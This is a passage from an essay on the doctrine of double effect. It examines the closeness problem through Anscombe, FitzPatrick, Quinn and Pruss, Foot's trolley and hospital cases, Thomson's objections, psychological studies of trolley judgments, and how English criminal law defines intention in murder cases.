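Anscombe returned to the cave in "Action, Intention and 'Double Effect'" (1982). *Reevaluating The Historical Evolution of Double Effect* (Rovie, 2006) sets out her argument. In this version, the potholers can also escape by moving a rock that blocks a second exit, but the rock will crush the stuck man's head. Anscombe thinks that blowing him up would be intentional killing, but that moving the rock may not be, because "it isn't his being crushed that gives the escape route".

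For Anscombe, whether the potholers intend to crush the man depends on where the rock is. If it has to roll down a slope before it reaches him, they can say they foresaw that it would crush him but did not intend it. But if it will crush his head immediately, and they know this, they "cannot pretend not to intend it". If they could not tell where the rock would go, they have an excuse, though Rovie adds that they have none if they avoided looking in case they saw something unwelcome.

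Anscombe's reason is that nobody can pick one description of an act and use it to exclude the others. The immediate facts about the means determine which descriptions the person has to admit. She had made the same complaint earlier about little speeches to oneself. Her reasoning also seems to apply to Bennett's bomber, who drops explosives on a crowd, and to the surgeon, who has a child's skull in his instrument.

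However, crushing the man's head does not help the potholers to escape, whether the rock rolls or drops. If they intend the crushing when the rock drops, as Anscombe holds, they intend something that is neither their end nor a means to it. She has therefore abandoned the strict view, at least for this case.

Immediacy also seems to be the wrong thing to add. The pump in Anscombe's *Intention* clicks at every stroke, which is about as immediate as a result can be, but she denied that the man makes the noise intentionally. In a similar example from FitzPatrick, you pull away a plank you need while someone is standing on it, and he falls at once and hurts himself. You wanted only the plank, and FitzPatrick thinks you may well have wronged him without intending his injury.

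Anscombe also came to see double effect as a "package deal" that includes both what is forbidden and what is allowed. When people hear that the potholers may move the rock but may not use the dynamite, they find the contrast "intolerably artificial and unnatural". She now defended only her principle of side-effects, which implies that moving a rock that will roll is not ruled out *as intentional killing*, though it might be ruled out for some other reason. This makes her position less artificial, but the potholers still need to know which deaths they would be intending.

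### Being blown up and being killed

FitzPatrick proposes that a harm is too close to a means when the means *constitutes* the harm and does not merely cause it. The dynamite causes the man to be blown to bits, but his being killed consists in his being blown to bits and is not a later effect of it. So the potholers cannot aim at one without aiming at the other, just as an archer cannot aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target.

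The same goes for the child, since having its skull crushed constitutes being seriously injured or killed. Nor can Bennett's bomber defend himself by saying that he only wanted to hit people hard enough to make them look dead, because being hit that hard by ordinary bombs constitutes being killed. Strategic Bomber's case is different because the destruction of the plant causes the children's deaths but does not constitute them.

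FitzPatrick can accept that each pilot performs a single act with many descriptions, because he is comparing what happens to the plant with what happens to the children, and these are two things even if one act causes both. Some people think it harsh to say that the surgeon intends a death she sees as a tragedy. FitzPatrick's answer is that her regret shows she does not want the death for its own sake, but she does want the skull crushed.

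FitzPatrick makes an exception for relations that exist only by convention. Suppose a university has a rule that any student with an F loses financial aid. A teacher who knows about the rule and thinks it is unfair gives a student an F because his work deserves it. Having an F constitutes being ineligible for aid, but it seems wrong to say that she intends to take his aid away. He suggests that she can attribute this result to the administrators who made the rule and enforce it. The potholers can't do the same, because nobody else is responsible for the fact that explosions kill people.

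The harder cases involve a delay between the act and its effect. A woman cuts an attacker with a knife to distract him while she escapes, knowing that he will bleed to death because no doctor is near. He dies the next day. FitzPatrick says that she intends the cut but not the death, because the cutting and the dying are clearly separate events.

Suppose the dynamite throws the stuck man clear of the cave with injuries that the potholers know will kill him the next day. By the same reasoning, they intend his injuries but not his death, although they would have intended his death if he had died in the blast. It is hard to believe that their intentions depend on how long he takes to die. FitzPatrick's account gives a clear answer about each explosion, and the answers differ even though the potholers have the same plan. He admits that his account has grey areas and says that we can tell day from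 night despite dusk, but neither explosion falls in a grey area.

FitzPatrick also discusses a bomber who destroys a whole area to kill one militant. He holds that destroying an area constitutes destroying the people in it, so this bomber cannot claim that the civilian deaths are a side effect. Sidgwick's revolutionary would presumably intend the passengers' deaths for the same reason, since he sets out to destroy the train they are in.

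Yet FitzPatrick thinks area bombing is still morally different from terror bombing, and plausibly less bad, because the area bomber has no use for the civilians' deaths. This applies the distinction between means and side effects to deaths that FitzPatrick has already classed with the intended ones. If the distinction still matters there, it may have been the important one all along.

### Involving the man in the explosion

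In a 1989 article, the philosopher Warren Quinn tried to do without closeness by distinguishing two kinds of harmful agency. In *direct agency*, the victim is harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves him in something to further her purpose through his involvement. In *indirect agency*, she intends no such involvement, or the involvement she intends does not contribute to the harm. Quinn thought that direct agency needs a stronger justification, though he did not think it is always wrong.

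The potholers involve the man in an explosion because they clear the exit by blowing him out of the way. The surgeon involves the child in the crushing of its skull, and the terror bomber involves the civilians in an air raid to frighten their government. Quinn does not need to know whether any of them strictly intends a death. Strategic Bomber, however, does not involve the children in anything for the sake of his plan. Quinn's distinction therefore separates the usual cases, but without settling which harms people intend. It might still show which harms are harder to justify.

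Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's account still faces the problem of closeness. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, but Sam is sitting nearby, so Jack makes up a story about music at the coffeehouse to get rid of him. Sam drives off, and a drunk driver kills him on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something to further his own purpose. He also violated Sam's right not to be deceived, which matters because Quinn limits direct agency to cases where the agent violates the victim's rights. On Quinn's account, then, Jack counts as a direct agent of Sam's death, although he told only a small lie.

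Quinn could require that the harm come from exactly the aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent's purpose. This would clear Jack, because he needed Sam out of the library, but the drive killed Sam. But as Fischer and colleagues point out, Bennett's bomber could then say that he needed the civilians to seem dead, and that actually dying harmed them. To condemn the bomber but not Jack, Quinn would have to explain how closely the useful aspect and the harm must be connected.

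FitzPatrick thinks that Quinn meant to include only involvement that the agent knows will be harmful. This natural repair excludes Jack's case, since he had no idea that Sam would die, but still covers the bomber's. FitzPatrick also defends Quinn against Bennett, who imagined doctors isolating infectious patients until protective masks arrive, knowing that by then it will be too late to cure them. The doctors do involve the patients in a quarantine, but the disease kills them, not the quarantine.

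Another case from Fischer and colleagues raises a problem that is harder for Quinn to solve. A terror bomber aims at a school, misses, and hits a hospital. She may still frighten the enemy as she hoped, but she did not deliberately involve anyone in the hospital in anything. Quinn therefore has to call this indirect agency, even though her intentions were very bad. He could still condemn her for trying to bomb the school, but that would not change how he classifies the deaths in the hospital.

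FitzPatrick develops his own objection from an example by the philosopher David Lewis. A bomber learns that the people of an enemy city have left without their government's knowledge. He plans to destroy the empty city so that the government will see it burning from afar and believe everyone is dead. At the last minute he discovers that the people have returned, and he bombs the city anyway. He would have done the same if they had stayed away, so their involvement does not serve his purpose. Quinn wanted to class this case with terror bombing, but he cannot do so under his own definition.

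FitzPatrick concludes that Quinn needs closeness after all, because destroying a full city is too close to destroying the people in it. But his intuition about the case is open to question. This bomber gains nothing from the deaths and might have been relieved to find the streets still empty. We can think his reason for going ahead was nowhere near good enough, and condemn him severely, without concluding that he aimed at killing anyone.

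### Is a criterion necessary?

In *The Closeness Problem*, chapter 5 of *Intention and Wrongdoing*, Stuchlik (2021) argues that philosophers have exaggerated the problem and that the doctrine needs no criterion of closeness. He also defends an Anscombe-style account of intentional action, although many people think the problem is especially serious for such accounts.

This has some merit in the cave case. Even if the potholers do not intend the man's *death*, they intend to blow a living man to pieces, and a doctrine that forbids intending grave injury to an innocent person forbids that. The same goes for crushing a child's skull. An amputation is also a grave injury, but the surgeon inflicts it for the patient's own good, so the prohibition would need an exception for surgery. The zookeeper case is harder, because the gunman can describe the injury, too, as an injury to a mammal.

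According to Chyrowicz, Alison Hills thinks a person could in principle intend to blow someone up without intending to kill him, if they failed to draw the obvious conclusion. But Hills also considers the reply that the potholers and the bomber do intend to kill, and are insincere if they deny it. This may well be true of most people who would offer such excuses, but it does not explain what an honest potholer has got wrong.

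Pruss points out that the examples are weaker objections than they seem. To refute the doctrine, a critic must show both that the agent does not intend the harm and that the act is wrong because of that harm. But the more strongly we feel that "I only wanted them to seem dead" is sophistry, the more reason we have to think the speaker did intend to kill.

Pruss believes the zookeeper case meets this challenge, so he replaces what a person intends with what she *accomplishes*, meaning whatever actually fulfils her plan. You planned to kill the first mammal you saw. The death that fulfilled this plan was a man's, so you accomplished a man's death, whatever description you had in mind. Strategic Bomber accomplishes the explosion but not the children's deaths it causes, because a cause is distinct from its effect.

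This solves the zookeeper case, but it has drawbacks. Suppose Fred hears a noisy animal next door, takes it for a rat and kills it by pumping chlorine gas under the door, but the animal is his neighbour Jennifer. Pruss says that Fred has accomplished her death and done something wrong, although he may not be culpable for killing her. His account also brings back Foot's original question about the cave. The potholers accomplish the man's death if his being blown up and his death are one event, but not if the first causes the second.

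In a later note, Pruss (2020) compares intentions to arrows and describes one strategy as broadening them so that they hit the forbidden target more easily. He doubts that any general theory of this kind covers all the cases. Philosophers are still writing about the problem, including Lee (2025) in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*. Chyrowicz finds the debate deadlocked and suspects that the examples are too different for one principle to cover. She recommends judging at least some of them individually, as Aquinas did with killing in self-defence.

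| Answer | Blowing up the man in the cave | Crushing the child's skull | Bombing civilians so that they seem dead | Hard case for this answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only accepts the death | Death not intended | Death not intended | Death intended, if killing people is how the bomber makes them look dead | The gunman who shoots the zookeeper as a mammal |
| Known, immediate results of the means are intended | Death intended | Death intended | Death intended | The pump that clicks at every stroke |
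| Harms that the means constitutes are intended | Death intended | Serious injury or death intended | Death intended | The man who dies the day after the explosion |
| Direct agency matters, not intended harm | Direct agency | Direct agency | Direct agency | The bomber who misses the school and hits a hospital |
| What the agent accomplishes matters | Death accomplished, if it is the same event as the blowing up | Death accomplished, if it is the same event as the crushing | Death accomplished | Fred, who takes his neighbour for a rat |

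## The runaway tram and the hospital gas: Foot on whether the distinction matters morally

After the story of the man in the cave, Foot puts the closeness problem aside. She chooses cases where hardly anyone would dispute what the agent aims at, and asks whether it matters morally that a death is only a side effect.

### Poisoned oil

Foot begins with a real crime in which merchants sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous and killed a number of innocent people. She compares them with unemployed gravediggers who get hold of the same oil and sell it, or perhaps secretly give it away, to create orders for graves.

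If every customer had survived, the merchants would still have had their money, but the gravediggers would have had no graves to dig. The deaths are therefore a side effect of the merchants' plan and a means in the gravediggers' plan. Foot thinks both groups are murderers, morally and legally. She adds that people who accept the doctrine of double effect can still find the merchants just as wicked, because earning a living does not justify causing innocent deaths, whether as a means or as a side effect.

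The doctrine is only that an act's permissibility sometimes depends on whether the harm it causes is part of the agent's plan. To test this, Foot needs examples in which people accept a death for a better reason than profit.

### The tram driver and the judge

The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thinks we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man.

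She compares him with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless a culprit is found for a certain crime. Nobody knows who committed it, and the judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Here too one person would die and five would be saved, but most of us would be appalled if the judge did this. Foot considers whether we object only to the corruption of justice. She then imagines a private person who kills an innocent man and passes him off as the criminal, and finds that we are still horrified.

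The doctrine of double effect can explain why we judge the two cases differently. The driver foresees that he will kill the man on the track, but the man's death does not help save the five. The judge needs the innocent man to die because nothing else will satisfy the mob.

The two deaths may also differ in how likely they are. In real life, the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on while the tram went past. The driver would not then jump down and "brain him with a crowbar". But if the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to make sure he died some other way. The judge must therefore count the death as certain when he weighs the good against the evil. Foot thinks this difference is very important in an uncertain world, but it does not support double effect, because it shows only that people who aim at a death are more likely to bring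 it about. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* likewise asks whether, probabilities aside, attacking someone differs morally from harming her as a side effect.

Foot offers a second pair of cases. A hospital is about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug that he needs to survive, when five more patients arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of that dose. We would regretfully let the one patient die. But we would not kill a man to make a serum from his body, even if it would save several people. The doctrine can explain this difference too, because only someone who kills for the serum aims at a death.

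Her last argument for the doctrine is about threats. Suppose a tyrant will torture five people unless we torture one. If we are as responsible for the torture we foresee as for the torture we inflict, he can make it our duty to torture someone just by threatening to do something worse. According to the doctrine, we may refuse, because he intends the torture of the five and we only foresee it.

### Injuring people and failing to help them

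Foot writes that she once found these arguments conclusive, but came to think that double effect seems convincing because people confuse it with a different distinction, between what we do and what we allow to happen. A person who wants someone dead may deliberately let him die, aiming at his death without causing it, whereas the tram driver kills a man without aiming at his death.

Foot explains her cases by distinguishing two kinds of duty. A *negative duty* is a duty not to injure people, for example by killing or robbing them. A *positive duty* is a duty to help them, for example by looking after one's children or elderly parents. Foot extends "positive duty" to cover acts of charity, which we may not strictly owe to anyone.

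Foot thinks negative duties, such as the duty not to injure, are generally stricter than positive duties, such as the duty to give aid. She says there is surely something wrong with most of us for allowing people in distant countries to starve, but that it would be nonsense to see no moral difference between letting them starve and sending them poisoned food. Failing to help can sometimes be as bad as injuring, as when a man lets his own child starve to death, but even he is not permitted to commit murder to get food for the child.

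The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge will not injure anybody if he refuses to frame and hang the innocent man. He has a duty to help the hostages, but his duty not to injure the man is stricter. So even though the driver may kill one person to save five, it doesn't follow that the judge may.

Foot explains the other cases in the same way. A hospital that withholds the scarce drug from one patient chooses whom to help, whereas a hospital that kills a man for serum injures one person to help others. We may refuse the tyrant because our duty not to torture people is stricter than our duty to stop others from torturing them.

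In a short reply published directly after Foot's essay, Anscombe says a doctor may give the whole dose to the first patient. None of the other five can complain that the doctor wasted the drug or owed it to them in particular, so she doesn't see whom he has wronged. But she agrees that helping more people is a good reason for choosing the five. This is enough for Foot's comparison, which only requires that the hospital *may* withhold the drug from one patient to save five.

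### The gas

So far, double effect and Foot's two kinds of duty have given the same answers. Foot then describes a case where they seem to differ.

A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would not help to save the five, since the gas would save them even if he survived the fumes. His death is therefore a side effect, like the death of the patient who does not get the scarce drug, yet it seems wrong to make the gas.

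| Case | The one person's death | Duties in conflict | Foot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tram driver | Side effect | Not to injure five; not to injure one | Steer towards the one man |
| The judge | Means | To help the hostages; not to injure the innocent man | Do not frame him |
| The scarce drug | Side effect | To help five; to help one | Save the five |
| The serum | Means | To help several; not to injure one | Do not kill him |
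| The gas | Side effect | To help five; not to injure one | Do not make the gas |

Foot supports her answer by saying that the dead man's relatives would presumably win if they sued the hospital. This is weak evidence that making the gas is wrong, because a court might also order the tram company to compensate the dead workman's family even if the driver was right to steer towards him. But most people would probably agree with her about the gas without thinking about the lawsuit.

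A defender of double effect can say that the doctrine does not permit the hospital to make the gas, because the fourth condition requires a proportionately grave reason for accepting the man's death. But if this means comparing the good effects with the bad, the condition gives the same result for the hospital and the driver, because each would save five people and kill one.

Foot's two cases can also be alike in most of the other things that the Catholic tradition weighs, such as how certain the death is. The exception is the strength of the agent's duty to prevent the harm, which could matter because a hospital has a special duty to look after its patients. But making the gas still seems wrong if a chemist does it in a workshop and the fumes will kill a stranger upstairs, to whom the chemist has no special duty of care. Requiring the agent to reduce the harm as far as possible doesn't separate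 the cases either, because Foot supposes that nobody can move the patient.

One could instead say that saving five lives is a good enough reason to choose between two groups when one must injure one of them anyway, but not to injure somebody who would otherwise be safe. This gives the right answers about the driver and the hospital, but only by building Foot's two kinds of duty into the fourth condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general criticism, which it associates with Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre. They argue that the condition is vague, and that once someone supplies specific principles for when a particular harm is justified, those principles alone determine what is permissible. The encyclopedia's own example is bombing in war. The customary law of war requires armies to warn civilians before an attack when circumstances permit, and to move those under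 their control away from military targets as far as feasible. We could not derive these duties just by comparing the expected deaths with the value of a munitions plant.

But the gas case does not refute the doctrine as Foot defines it. On her definition, it is *sometimes* permissible to cause as a side effect a harm that one may not aim at, so it can still be wrong to cause this one. The case shows that double effect cannot explain all of our judgments about killing and saving people, not that it explains none of them. Foot herself concluded in 1967 that the distinction plays only "a quite subsidiary role" in the cases she discusses.

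Returning to abortion, Foot thinks a surgeon may kill the child if mother and child will otherwise both die, whether the death is a means or a side effect. The same would be true of the man in the cave if he were going to drown anyway. She calls this a great objection to people who say one may never directly intend an innocent person's death. She is less sure about a craniotomy where the child would survive if the surgeon let the mother die. If the child has the same rights as other people, she thinks it might be right to forbid the operation, but her reason would be that we generally may not kill one innocent person to save another.

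### What changed Foot's mind

Foot later changed her mind. In a footnote to "Morality, Action and Outcome" (1985), which Cavanaugh (2016) quotes in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, she says she had argued, "wrongly, as I now think", that it makes no moral difference whether an intention is direct or indirect. Foot slightly exaggerates her earlier view here, since in 1967 she had already allowed that in some cases the fact that we would be *using* someone might settle what to do.

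One case that troubled Foot was already in her earlier essay. We are about to give food to a beggar, but then remember that doctors need bodies for medical research, and let him starve. Under Foot's distinction between negative and positive duties, he seems to be in the same position as the patient who does not get the scarce drug, since we only fail to help him. Letting him die should therefore be permissible if research on his body would save several people. In 1967, Foot admitted that it seemed to matter that we were aiming at his death, but she suggested that we probably see letting him starve as a breach of a negative duty. It is hard to see why it would be one unless our aim makes the difference.

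In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Foot no longer explains the beggar's case this way. She distinguishes between starting or sustaining a sequence of events that ends in someone's death and allowing such a sequence to continue. This covers the same cases as her earlier distinction between killing and letting die, but does not rely on the word "kill", which people might also use for turning off a respirator. We only allow the beggar's hunger to continue, yet we may not let him die for the sake of his body. Foot concludes that this is wrong because of the deliberate intention of evil.

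She does not think it is always wrong to aim at what one allows. Suppose a man is losing his grip on a possession that only harms him. It may be wrong to take it from him but reasonable to refuse to get it back for him, even if we want him to lose it. This case differs from the beggar's because losing the possession is not an evil, whereas the beggar's death is.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains her change of mind by comparing two similar cases. A hospital may withhold a drug from one patient because five others need it, but not in order to use his organs for the five after he dies. The hospital lets one man die in both cases, so the distinction between doing and allowing cannot explain why only the first is permissible. Foot thinks that only double effect adequately explains this. But she also thinks we need the distinction between doing and allowing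 to explain what is wrong with starting a fatal sequence for the sake of something else, as the oil merchants do.

In 1984, Foot still thinks it would be wrong to make the gas, even though the poisoning is "a mere side effect". However, she now discusses a different version of the tram case, in which a bystander can switch the points. Unlike the driver, he will not have killed anyone if he does nothing. Her earlier account therefore suggests that he must leave the points alone, because he would be injuring one man to help five.

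Foot replies that he may switch them because he would be diverting a fatal sequence, not starting a new one. She thinks we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people, but we may divert a flood to a place where fewer people will drown. If she is right, it should also matter where the hospital's fumes come from. Suppose they are already leaking towards a ward with five patients, and an engineer can turn a vent to send them into a room with one patient instead. By Foot's reasoning, the engineer may turn the vent, although the hospital may not make the gas. This seems plausible, but she does not say much about why diverting is so different from starting. In both cases, the patient in the single room would have been safe if no one had acted.

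### Guided by evil

Foot's beggar example suggests that it can matter whether we aim at a death, but it does not explain why. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that a reason not to twist someone's arm is a reason not to *aim* at the harm. The reason cannot just be that it is bad for people to have their arms twisted, because then I would have as much reason to stop others from doing it as to refrain myself. Nor can it be that I have made not twisting arms my personal project, because I could give that up whenever I liked.

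The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended a reason of this kind in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). When we aim at something, we let it guide what we do, and adjust our actions if it looks as though it will not happen. So if a person aims at an evil, even as a means, his action is "guided by evil". But Nagel thinks the essence of evil is that it should repel us, and he compares aiming at it to swimming "head-on against the normative current".

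If a passer-by gave the beggar some bread, the people waiting for his body would have a reason to take the bread away. But if somebody brought another dose of the scarce drug to the hospital, the doctors would gladly save all six patients. Bratman also says that intentions guide what people do next, and Nagel uses this feature of intentions to explain what is wrong with aiming at a harm.

One could object that the judge is guided by evil only up to a point. He is trying to save the hostages, and would let the innocent man go if the mob went home. The judge could also say that a person who refuses to frame the man cares more about keeping his own aims clean than about five people's lives. Nagel's defender can reply that the innocent man also has a complaint. As long as the mob is outside, the judge has to treat everything that might keep the man alive as an obstacle. This attitude is disturbing,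 but not obviously bad enough to outweigh five lives. Nagel's argument also cannot explain what is wrong with making the gas, because nobody is guided by the death of the man in the other room.

### The doctor who wants revenge

Some philosophers who reject consequentialism still deny that intentions affect what we may do. Judith Jarvis Thomson is one, and Cavanaugh quotes her argument from a 1999 paper on physician-assisted suicide. In her example, a patient is in terrible pain and desperately wants an injection that will relieve it but also kill him. Only one doctor is available, and she hates him. If she gives him the injection, her aim will be to kill him out of revenge.

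According to the doctrine of double effect, the doctor may not give the injection, because she would be aiming at the patient's death. Thomson adds that a doctor who could not tell whether she was aiming only at pain relief would not be allowed to proceed either. The patient would then have to go on suffering because of something in the doctor's mind. Thomson says this "cannot be right". She thinks the doctor's hatred shows that she is a bad person but does not affect whether she may give the injection.

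T. M. Scanlon similarly separates a person's intentions from the permissibility of her act. Markoč (2016) also defends this kind of view, arguing that an intention may show what kind of person someone is but is never in itself a reason why an act is forbidden. Cavanaugh traces one argument for such views to W. D. Ross. The argument is that I can have a duty to do only what I am able to do, and I cannot produce a motive in myself at a moment's notice, so I cannot have a duty to act from a particular motive now.

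Cavanaugh thinks the doctor who is unsure of her intentions may go ahead, because she is at least confident that she wants to relieve the pain, and nobody else can do it. But he holds that the vengeful doctor will act wrongly whether she gives the injection, which would be a malicious killing, or withholds it, which would breach her duty to relieve her patient's pain. He thinks this is her own fault, because she could once have avoided becoming so hateful. He compares her with a man in Aquinas who has a duty to give alms but will give only out of vanity. Cavanaugh also argues that a bad agent is someone who acts badly, just as a bad ballerina is someone who dances badly, so Thomson cannot condemn the doctor so severely while approving of what she does.

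This answers Ross's argument but does not help the patient. Even if the doctor is to blame for her predicament, she still has to decide whether to pick up the syringe, and telling her that she will be wrong either way does not help her decide. The comparison with the ballerina is also doubtful. We judge a ballerina by her dancing, but we can judge a person by her reasons as well as her actions. A man who keeps a promise only because he hopes to be praised for it has still done what he promised.

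Thomson's example may not be a good test of double effect, though, because the doctrine is about harms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does not apply if an earlier death would be good for the patient and he agrees to it. The encyclopedia also notes that opioids rarely suppress breathing when doctors use them properly, so real doctors seldom face this choice.

The tram case avoids these problems. Suppose the driver recognises the man on the side track as an old enemy, and steers towards him only because he wants him dead. He has done something horrible, but it would be strange to tell him that he should have steered towards the five. This supports Thomson. A defender of double effect could say that the driver should have steered towards his enemy in order to save the five. But he may be unable to change his reason in time, which is the difficulty Sidgwick saw in the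 case of the malicious prosecutor.

The doctrine could still be right about the judge. We can tell him that he may not frame the innocent man without asking whether he hates the man, because we can see from his plan that it works only if the man dies. *Objective Double Effect* develops a version of the doctrine along these lines, on which a benefit to some people counts less in favour of an act, or not at all, if it comes at the expense of others. The doctrine then means that the ends do not justify the means, whatever the agent's state of mind. The vengeful driver may steer towards his enemy, because saving the five does not require the enemy's death.

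A version that ignores what people intend also has difficulties. Suppose Strategic Bomber destroys the munitions plant, but Enemy has plenty of munitions elsewhere and surrenders only out of grief for the children. The benefit has come from the children's deaths, although he never planned it that way, and it seems odd to count this against his decision to fly. The obvious fix is to judge his decision by how he could reasonably have expected the raid to work. A defender of this version could then keep the distinction between means and side effects while agreeing with Thomson that the driver's hatred does not make it wrong to turn the tram.

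Reibetanz (1998) gives a historical reason to separate these questions, claiming that the doctrine began as a way to judge people's character, not as a test of which actions are wrong.

### What people say about the tram

Foot relies heavily on what "we" would say about her cases. Psychologists have since asked large numbers of people, and Simon Fitzpatrick (2014) discusses the results in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*. (He is not the FitzPatrick who wrote about closeness.) In studies by Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman, John Mikhail, Joshua Greene and others, people tend to say that a bystander may flick a switch to divert a runaway tram from five people to one, but may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the tram, even though this would also kill one person and save five. Researchers have found this pattern among people of various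 ages and cultural backgrounds.

Mikhail thinks the pattern shows that people unconsciously apply something like the doctrine of double effect. He suggests that the principle may be innate, because it seems too complex for children to work out from the examples they see.

To test whether people are only reacting to the push, researchers changed the footbridge case so that the bystander presses a button that drops the man in front of the tram. More people then say that the bystander may do it, so physical force seems to make some difference. But most studies find that people still approve of this much less than of flicking the switch. Results vary somewhat, and a significant minority would nearly always allow the push. Other researchers have found that people's answers can depend on the wording and order of the cases, though Fitzpatrick thinks the overall pattern is too robust to explain away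 by these effects.

It is less clear that the pattern has anything to do with intention. As Fitzpatrick points out, the bystander on the footbridge needs the large man to stop the tram but does not need him to get hurt, and would be happy if the man walked away. On a strict account of intention, the man's injuries are a side effect, so double effect would not explain why people object to the push. Fitzpatrick thinks Quinn's distinction fits the results better, because the bystander deliberately involves the large man in stopping the tram, but not the man on the side track.

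Foot's later account also fits these results. The person at the switch diverts a fatal sequence, while the person on the footbridge starts a new one, whether he uses his hands or a button. Comparing the switch with the footbridge therefore cannot show whether people care about the bystander's aims or about where the danger came from. Asking them about the gas would be more informative, because the death there is a side effect of a new danger. If people object to making the gas as strongly as they object to the push, their objection to the push may depend little on what the bystander intends.

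Even a clear answer would show only how people judge these cases, and their judgments may be mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson once thought that the bystander may divert the tram, but in 2008 she argued that he must not, and that people who disagree have not reflected enough.

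## The bomb on the insured aircraft: foreseen results in criminal law

In England and Wales, a person who kills someone unlawfully commits murder only if he intended to kill or to cause serious injury. Without that intention, he is usually guilty of manslaughter at most. A judge must give a murderer a life sentence but can give a shorter sentence for manslaughter. So when a defendant foresaw a death but did not want it, his conviction and sentence can depend on whether he intended it.

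The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to claim the insurance on the aircraft. He has nothing against the passengers and crew, but he knows they will all die when the bomb goes off in mid-air. Glanville Williams, a Cambridge criminal lawyer, used the example in a 1965 book. The Law Commission, the public body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, borrowed it, and the judge Lord Hailsham then took it from the Law Commission.

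Duff's test is whether the agent would have failed if the result had not occurred. Suppose the passengers and crew all parachute to safety while the aircraft falls into the sea. The bomber can still claim the money, so his plan has worked. By this test he did not intend the deaths. If he had also been counting on the deaths to get rid of witnesses, their survival would have spoiled part of his plan, and he would have intended the deaths.

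FitzPatrick's account of closeness might lead to a different answer, because the bomber sets out to destroy an aircraft with people in it. Lawyers have mostly avoided this dispute by focusing on what the bomber knew.

### Why lawyers want to call it murder

Hardly anyone thinks the bomber should be guilty only of manslaughter. He decided that a planeload of people would die so that he could have some money. He knew that the passengers were in as much danger from him as if he had wanted them dead.

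The law can reach a murder verdict either by counting the deaths as intended or by treating knowledge that death is certain as a separate state of mind that is enough for murder. Williams preferred the first approach. On his view, a person intends the results he wants and those he foresees as certain. He thought the legal meaning of "intention" should be close to the ordinary meaning but need not be identical to it, and he complained that philosophers who tried to help lawyers confused the two meanings.

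Williams rejected Bentham's lower threshold of likelihood because it made intention too wide. In one of his examples, a robber drives at a police officer, thinking there is an appreciable chance that the officer will jump out of the way. Williams calls this extreme recklessness, not intention. The robber may escape without hurting anyone, and may be hoping to. The bomber has no such hope, because his plan cannot work in the way he expects unless people die.

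Williams also thought certainty gave juries a clearer standard. Lawyers speak of *virtual* certainty because nobody can be absolutely certain about the future. A timer may jam, or a passenger may find the bomb. Williams argued that this phrase starts from a clear idea and weakens it only slightly, whereas "overwhelming probability" leaves it unclear how much probability is enough. He added that knowing about a result does not amount to intending it if a person can do nothing about it. A father in hospital who learns that nobody is looking after his child at home does not intentionally neglect the child if he has no way to help.

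Duff preferred the second way. He argued for a narrow definition of intention, but accepted that in practice the bomber must be guilty of murder, and proposed adding a new mental element to the crime. As with Barrett, he thought the bomber kills *intentionally* but without the *intention* of killing. Williams thought this distinction was too subtle for a courtroom, because no judge or jury would see a difference between an intentional killing and an intended one.

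Williams is probably right about juries, but Duff's proposal doesn't require them to notice the difference. A judge could tell the jury that a defendant is guilty of murder if he meant to kill or knew that he would. The proposal would also leave Parliament free to require a purpose for some crimes and only knowledge for others. Under Williams's definition, "intention" covers both, so a legislator who wants to require a purpose needs another word.

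### How English judges arrived at virtual certainty

Parliament has never defined intention for the law of murder. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided *R v Woollin* in 1998. In that case, Lord Steyn reviewed judges' earlier attempts to define intention and found that none had settled the law satisfactorily.

In *DPP v Smith* (1961), a driver trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car and killed the policeman. The House of Lords treated the driver as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this in 1967, so a jury must now consider what the defendant himself intended or foresaw.

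In *R v Hyam* (1975), Hyam burnt down the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. She said she had only meant to frighten her rival. The trial judge told the jury to convict her of murder if she knew it was highly probable that she would cause death or serious injury. The House of Lords upheld the conviction by three votes to two, but each judge in the majority used a different test. One required high probability, another only probability, and the third "a serious risk".

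In *R v Moloney* (1985), a man and his stepfather argued about which of them could load a shotgun and fire it faster, and the man shot his stepfather dead. Lord Bridge narrowed the test, saying that foresight could establish intention only if the probability foreseen was "little short of overwhelming". But the questions he suggested for juries asked whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of the act and whether the defendant foresaw it as one, without mentioning probability. Critics pointed out that conception is a natural consequence of sex but not necessarily a probable one.

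Lord Bridge also imagined a man who boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester, although he only wants to escape from someone chasing him. He thought the man clearly intends to go to Manchester. This is doubtful by Duff's test, because boarding the plane was the man's means of escape, and he would still have escaped if bad weather had diverted it to Leeds. Duff thought that if the man were asked whether he intended to go to Manchester, his answer might depend on why someone was asking. Williams replied that lawyers need to consider only the legal context. He thought that if intentionally going to Manchester were a crime, the man should not be able to defend himself by saying that he was only running away.

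In *R v Hancock and Shankland* (1986), two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge onto a road where a taxi was taking another miner to work, killing the taxi driver. They said they had only meant to block the road and frighten the miner. The trial judge put Lord Bridge's questions to the jury, which convicted both men of murder. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the House of Lords agreed that the questions were misleading. Lord Scarman told judges to explain that the more probable a result is, the more likely it is that the defendant foresaw and intended it. He did not say how probable the result had to be, and Lord Steyn later observed that a jury might reasonably ask that question.

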